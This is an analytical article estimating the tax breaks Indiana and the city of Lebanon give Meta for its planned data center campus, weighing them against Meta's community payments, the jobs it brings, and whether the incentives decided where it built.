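Meta will probably save the most on equipment, because servers wear out or become obsolete long before buildings do. Ed Soliday, the Republican state representative who sponsored the exemption, suggested that a data center planned for Hammond, Indiana, might spend $5 billion on new equipment every five years, Davies reported. At the high end, Huang's estimate implies about $35 billion of Nvidia hardware for a full gigawatt. The table shows the 7% tax on both amounts and on half of Huang's, assuming that Meta uses the whole campus throughout, replaces all its equipment every five years at constant prices, and would otherwise owe tax on all of it.

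| Equipment in use | Tax waived per year | Over 35 years | Over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $70 million | $2.5 billion | $3.5 billion |
| $17.5 billion | $245 million | $8.6 billion | $12.3 billion |
| $35 billion | $490 million | $17.2 billion | $24.5 billion |

The first row would fit a campus with many ordinary servers or empty halls, and the last would require expensive AI chips in every building. The totals overstate the early years, when only some buildings will be open. If servers lasted seven years instead of five, every figure would fall by 29%. The 50-year totals would be about half as large if discounted at 3% a year to reflect that future money is worth less than money now.

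Electricity adds a smaller but steadier amount. CAC starts from a yearly bill of $492.6 million, which Indiana Michigan Power (I&M) estimated for a 1,000 MW data center in its own territory:

$492.6 million × 7% = $34.5 million a year

The waived tax comes to about $34 million a year, or $1.7 billion over 50 years if electricity rates never rise. This estimate uses I&M's bill, which works out to about $62 per MWh at a 90% load factor. However, I&M won't serve Lebanon, and Boone REMC hasn't published what Meta will pay. The waived tax would be about $23 million a year at the same price and a 60% load factor, and about $50 million a year at $90 per MWh and a 90% load factor.

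On these assumptions, the finished campus would save between $93 million and $540 million in sales tax a year. The range is wide mainly because Meta hasn't said what computers it will install.

### What Indiana has waived so far

Indiana waived $655 million in data center sales tax in 2025, according to Citizens Action Coalition. The group says the state disclosed the figure only after Good Jobs First, a research group, criticized it for not reporting such losses. At the 7% sales tax rate, that is the tax on about $9.4 billion of purchases. *Indiana report details $825 million in data center tax breaks* (Smith and Bonilla Muñiz, 2026) reports that a state study put the total since 2019 at $825 million. If the two figures use the same accounting, 2025 alone made up almost four-fifths of the total, even though Meta hadn't yet broken ground in Lebanon.

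The state had trouble predicting how much tax it would lose. In 2025 its analysts expected Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others to qualify for tax breaks on $2.2 billion to $13.2 billion of equipment, according to WFYI's *Data center tax breaks could leave Indiana $2.2 billion short* (2025). The figure in that headline is the value of the equipment, not the lost tax. At 7%, the lost tax would be about $150 million to $900 million, so the $825 million is already close to the top of the range.

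Bloomberg Tax's *Data centers won billions in tax breaks* reports much bigger forecasting errors in other states. Virginia's exemption cost $1.6 billion in fiscal 2025, about 16 times the first annual projections. Texas expected to lose $130 million and lost more than $1 billion. Georgia's cost rose from $10 million in 2020 to $625 million. Part of the growth came from attracting more data centers, which was the purpose of the exemptions, so the errors don't prove that the policies failed. But they suggest that states commit to these exemptions without knowing roughly what they will cost.

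In 2026 the Indiana Senate voted to make data centers pay local governments at least 1% of their electricity costs and equipment purchases, or about $4.9 million a year on I&M's estimated power bill alone. After private meetings between legislators and industry lobbyists, the final law dropped the equipment portion and capped the payment at 1% of the sales tax saved on electricity. Soliday told Davies that the Senate's version had become "so huge" that he questioned whether lawmakers wanted to go that far. Meta won't owe the smaller payment either, because Lebanon approved its campus too early.

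Lawmakers also ordered the study that produced the $825 million figure. The Indiana Finance Authority prepared the 102-page document with the IEDC and released it on December 1, according to Indianapolis Business Journal's *State report details $825M in data center tax breaks* (2026). The IEDC therefore helped evaluate an exemption that it grants. *Indiana is offering millions in data center tax breaks* (Beck and Cassel, 2026) reported that the study lacked the evidence to determine the full financial impact. DeLaney, the Indianapolis Democrat who had criticized the LEAP land deals, called the study "a very good starting point" and asked for a hearing and limits on the tax breaks, according to Indianapolis Business Journal's *Rep. Ed DeLaney calls for hearing on Indiana data center study* (2026).

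### Property tax in Lebanon

Indiana taxes a company's land and buildings as real property and its equipment, including servers, as personal property. Under Lebanon's 2024 deal, Meta pays half the usual tax on real property for ten years and none on personal property for 35 years, IBJ reported.

DatacenterDynamics' *Meta set to develop 1500 acre data center campus outside Indianapolis Indiana* breaks down Gentry's 15-year estimate of $114.6 million for the first phase: more than $80 million in property tax and more than $33 million in community payments. But the announced community payment of $1.5 million a year would total only $22.5 million over 15 years. The payments may rise over time, or the $33 million may include something else. If neither is true, the first phase would bring in closer to $104 million.

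The property tax figure gives a rough idea of what the building abatement is worth. If Meta pays half the tax for ten years and the full amount for five, it pays the equivalent of ten full years:

$80 million ÷ 10 = $8 million a year in full

Meta would then pay about $4 million a year in property tax for the first decade and about $8 million a year after that. If the buildings' taxable value stays the same, the abatement would save the company about $40 million on the first phase.

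The equipment abatement is probably worth more. Suppose Meta has $5 billion of equipment in use, the lowest amount in the sales tax table. If its taxable value averages 40% of the purchase price because of depreciation, and the tax rate is 2%:

$5 billion × 0.40 × 0.02 = $40 million a year

Abatements elsewhere suggest that about $40 million a year is a realistic estimate for Lebanon's equipment abatement. St. Joseph County, Indiana, gave up $38 million in the first half of 2026 on Amazon's campus near New Carlisle, according to Gerber. *Meta Data Center Receiving Approximately $50 Million a Year in Tax Breaks* (Bailey, 2026) describes a similar deal in Mason County, Kentucky. At $40 million a year, Lebanon's abatement would be more than four times the most Meta would pay the city in community payments.

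The announced cost of the campus has more than doubled since Lebanon made this deal, but the city's expected income may not have doubled. Lebanon will collect more property tax if the extra money goes mostly to buildings. If it goes mostly to servers, and the same terms apply to later phases, the city will collect almost nothing extra for 35 years.

It is also unclear how much the county and schools will get. Gentry's figures don't divide the revenue among local governments, and the campus is in a TIF district. In August 2026 Zuckerberg cited teachers in Richland Parish, Louisiana, receiving $50,000 bonuses because Meta's campus had increased tax revenue there. Lebanon's schools are less likely to get a similar windfall while the TIF fund collects the new tax and the equipment is exempt.

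Governor Braun no longer supports such deals. Gerber reported that he told an energy conference in November 2026 that data centers should not receive local abatements, because "these are the richest companies in the world" and they should be enhancing the community. But two months earlier, Indianapolis had approved an abatement of more than $240 million for a $4.3 billion data center, according to Cassel (2026) in *City approves $240 million tax break*. That is between five and six cents per dollar invested. At that rate, a $10 billion campus would get about $560 million, though Lebanon's terms may be quite different.

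### What Meta has promised in return

Meta's promises to Lebanon and Boone County vary a great deal in size and in how firmly they commit the company:

| Promise | Amount | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Community payments to the city | $1.5 million a year per completed phase | Part of the deal with the city, so probably enforceable |
| Public water and wastewater projects | More than $75 million | Utility agreements may cover some of it |
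| Public roads | About $45 million | Announced plan |
| Help with energy bills | $1 million a year for 20 years | Announced donation |
| Preschool Access Fund | $300,000 | Gift presented in October 2026 |
| Future Is For Everyone Fund | A share of $1 billion | Pledge with no amount for Lebanon |
| Job training and community grants | No overall amount | Announced programs |

The community payments are the firmest commitment because Meta agreed to them in return for the city's incentives, but Meta owes them only for phases it completes. If it stopped after two phases, the city would get $3 million a year instead of $9 million. The payments could also depend on how a completed phase is defined, since Meta might open a building well before it finished the rest of the phase.

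The $75 million for roads and water is Meta's largest immediate contribution, but much of it pays for things the campus needs. The official announcement, published by Clinton County Daily News, counts the money toward Meta's promise to cover all the water and sewer costs of its own site. Other users may benefit from the new pipes and roads, but the spending is closer to a construction cost than a gift. Without it, Lebanon or the state would have had to pay.

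The energy assistance is a donation of $1 million a year, or $20 million in all. Each year's donation could give 2,000 families $500 each. According to the official announcement, the money will go to the Boone REMC Community Fund, but Gerber names the Boone County Community Trust. These may be two names for the same program, or the plan may have changed.

Lebanon could eventually get more from Meta's $1 billion fund. If Meta divided the fund equally among its 27 US data centers, each community would get about $37 million, but Meta may not divide it equally. The fund is for places where Meta "owns and operates" a data center, so it isn't clear whether Lebanon would still qualify if Meta sold most of the campus to investors, as it did in Louisiana and Texas.

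Kasia Tarczynska, a researcher at Good Jobs First, argues that donations are a poor substitute for taxes. In a Mirror Indy interview republished by WFYI, she said that when a company avoids property tax and then gives money to schools, the gifts are "just a charity." The $300,000 for preschool in Lebanon may do a lot of good, but Meta chose the amount and the purpose. Elected officials would have made those choices with tax revenue, which would have arrived every year.

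If Meta completed all six phases immediately and paid Lebanon $9 million a year for 35 years, the payments would total $315 million. The roads, water projects and energy assistance it has promised would bring the total to about $455 million. Over the same period, the state would waive about $1.2 billion in sales tax on electricity alone, at $34.5 million a year. This comparison leaves out property tax. The state gives up the sales tax, while Lebanon and its neighbors receive most of the payments, so the city could come out ahead even if Indiana as a whole does not.

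### The jobs

The state expects more than 4,000 construction workers at the peak and about 300 permanent jobs. The estimate of permanent jobs has grown with the project. In 2024 IBJ reported up to 50 jobs in the first phase, and WRTV later reported 50 to 80, with about 200 on the finished campus.

Meta's 300 jobs would be a lot for a data center. Mirror Indy found that recent Indiana contracts typically promised 8 to 50. In Texas, 53 local tax agreements covering 34 data centers guaranteed only 465 jobs in total, about 14 per data center, and roughly half of the agreements had no job requirement (Cobler and Keemahill, 2026, *Texas local governments giving up more than $1 billion to data centers*). Meta's 300 jobs are expected, not guaranteed, so the Texas figures aren't directly comparable.

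For the power it will use, though, the campus will employ very few people. I&M told regulators in 2024 that the data centers coming to its territory would create about 0.26 jobs per megawatt, compared with 41 for other businesses that had recently moved there or expanded. Lebanon would be typical of data centers:

300 jobs ÷ 1,000 MW = 0.3 jobs per MW

Comparing electricity use per job matters most where electricity is scarce, because a data center may then use power that another employer needs. Most employers use little electricity, so almost any office or assembly plant would compare well with a data center. The contrast is smaller for investment per job. Meta plans to spend about $33 million for each permanent job, and Eli Lilly about $10 million for each of the 1,300 jobs it expects at LEAP.

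The $34.5 million tax break on electricity would come to $115,000 a year for each permanent job, more than the roughly $75,000 that Meta planned to pay full-time workers in the first phase. Inskeep calculated a figure of more than $200,000 for Google's data center in Fort Wayne, which has fewer jobs and needs more power.

While construction lasts, it will bring in more income tax than the permanent jobs. If 4,000 workers each earned $80,000 in the busiest year and paid about 3% in state income tax, Indiana would collect $9.6 million. The 300 permanent workers would pay about $0.7 million a year. The construction revenue will fall as Meta completes the buildings, while the sales tax exemption could continue for decades.

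People from Lebanon may get only some of these jobs. The state's announcement sets no target for local hiring. Meta and the state say the campus will "support" 300 operational jobs, which could include guards, cleaners and technicians who work for contractors. Meta has promised money for local workforce programs, and it chose Indianapolis as one of four locations for a program that trains people to build its data centers (Wright, 2026, *Meta starts data center workforce development program in Indiana*). The training could help central Indiana workers get construction jobs in Lebanon and similar work after the campus is finished.

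The effect on other local businesses is harder to measure. The Data Center Coalition, an industry lobbying group, commissioned a study that credited data center growth with more than $327 million in Indiana state and local tax revenue in 2023. Supporters can reasonably argue that counting only data center employees misses builders, suppliers and the businesses where workers spend their wages. But the study covers a year before Indiana's largest AI campuses opened. Determining whether the state came out ahead would also require subtracting the tax breaks and estimating what would have happened without them. State fiscal analysts concluded in 2025 that they couldn't estimate the exemption's economic impact "due to data limitations," and the state's 2026 study didn't resolve the problem.

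### Would Meta have come without the tax breaks?

The sales tax exemption costs Indiana nothing if Meta would have built elsewhere without it, because the state can't tax servers in Ohio. If Meta would have come anyway, Indiana is giving up the full amount for no return. People outside the company can't know which is true, but they can calculate how likely the first case has to be for the exemption to pay off.

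Suppose the campus brings Indiana benefits worth B a year, not counting sales tax, and the exemption waives F a year. If p is the chance that the exemption decided Meta's choice, Indiana breaks even when:

p × B = (1 − p) × F, so p = F ÷ (B + F)

Take F as about $105 million, from the lowest equipment estimate plus CAC's figure for electricity:

| Yearly benefit to Indiana | Chance needed to break even |
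|---|---|
| $10 million | 91% |
| $50 million | 68% |
| $100 million | 51% |

The middle row is close to what local governments might eventually collect. Six phases like the first, each paying $8 million in property tax after the abatement ends, would bring in $57 million a year, including the community payments. Wages would add to the benefit only to the extent that people earned more than they would have in other jobs, and public costs would reduce it. If Meta fills the campus with more expensive chips, the exemption is worthwhile only if it is even more likely to have been decisive.

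Tarczynska argues that subsidies rarely decide where companies build. She told Mirror Indy that companies choose a place for cheap energy, available land and low risk of disasters, and that subsidies come "really late in the process." CAC's list of Indiana's attractions puts subsidies first but also includes power lines, gas pipelines, fiber-optic networks and low costs. The state also offered Meta 1,500 acres in one place at LEAP.

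Her point about timing applies better to Lebanon's property tax deal than to the state exemption. Gentry began courting Meta about two years before the council voted on the local incentives, so Meta had already put a lot of work into the site by then. Gentry expected no specific state incentives in 2024, but that doesn't show Meta was willing to pay the sales tax, because the exemption had been law since 2019 and Meta could count on it from the first meeting.

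NetChoice, a technology trade group, defends the exemption as ordinary tax policy. Indiana farmers don't pay sales tax on a new combine, and manufacturers don't pay it on a production line, so it sees no reason to tax a data center's servers. It also argues that the investment would otherwise go to another state. The comparison has some merit, since businesses can pass a sales tax on equipment on to their customers. But the exemption applies only to companies that meet a large minimum investment. A small Indiana firm still pays 7% on its servers, which is hard to justify if servers deserve the same treatment as combines.

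The argument about competition is stronger. All four states bordering Indiana have their own data center exemptions. If Meta had been choosing between similar sites in Indiana and Ohio, a 7% tax on billions of dollars of equipment could easily have outweighed differences in land or construction costs. Indiana probably needed some exemption to compete when Meta was choosing its site, but that may be changing. Governors or governors-elect in all four neighboring states, and in Wisconsin, have paused their exemptions or supported scaling them back, according to Inside INdiana Business' *As neighboring states sour on data centers, will Indiana cash in?* (2026). Indiana could keep its exemption and attract more data centers, or offer a smaller one and still compete.

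Meta probably didn't need a 50-year exemption. Companies care much more about savings in the next decade than about savings after 2060. If Meta saves the same amount each year and discounts the future at 8% a year, extending an exemption from 35 years to 50 makes it only about 5% more valuable to Meta today. For a state that discounts at 3%, which is closer to the cost of government borrowing, the same extension raises the cost by about 20%. Indiana could have offered a shorter exemption with little effect on Meta's decision and saved future taxpayers a lot of money.

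The evidence is mixed on whether Meta would have come to Lebanon without the local abatement. IBJ reported that Meta's agreement to come depended largely on the council approving the incentives. But companies have reason to say this, and officials can't easily test it. In St. Joseph County, economic development officials indicated in 2024 that Amazon would leave without its tax breaks. Randy Figg, a county councilman who voted for them, told Gerber that he now doubts Amazon would have left and regrets his vote.

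Justin Ross, a public finance economist at Indiana University, told Gerber that many local officials didn't understand their bargaining power when data centers first came to the state. They have more of it now because moratoriums or bans in 36 of Indiana's 92 counties leave developers fewer places to build. In December 2026 the developer of a $1.4 billion data center in Indianapolis withdrew its request for a $113 million abatement days before a council vote, according to the Indianapolis Business Journal's *East-side data center withdraws $113M tax-abatement request* (2026). If the developer builds without the abatement, other cities will have a good reason to refuse the next request. Lebanon had less evidence to work with in 2024, but Meta had already spent two years on the site, and the council could at least have asked for a shorter abatement on the equipment.
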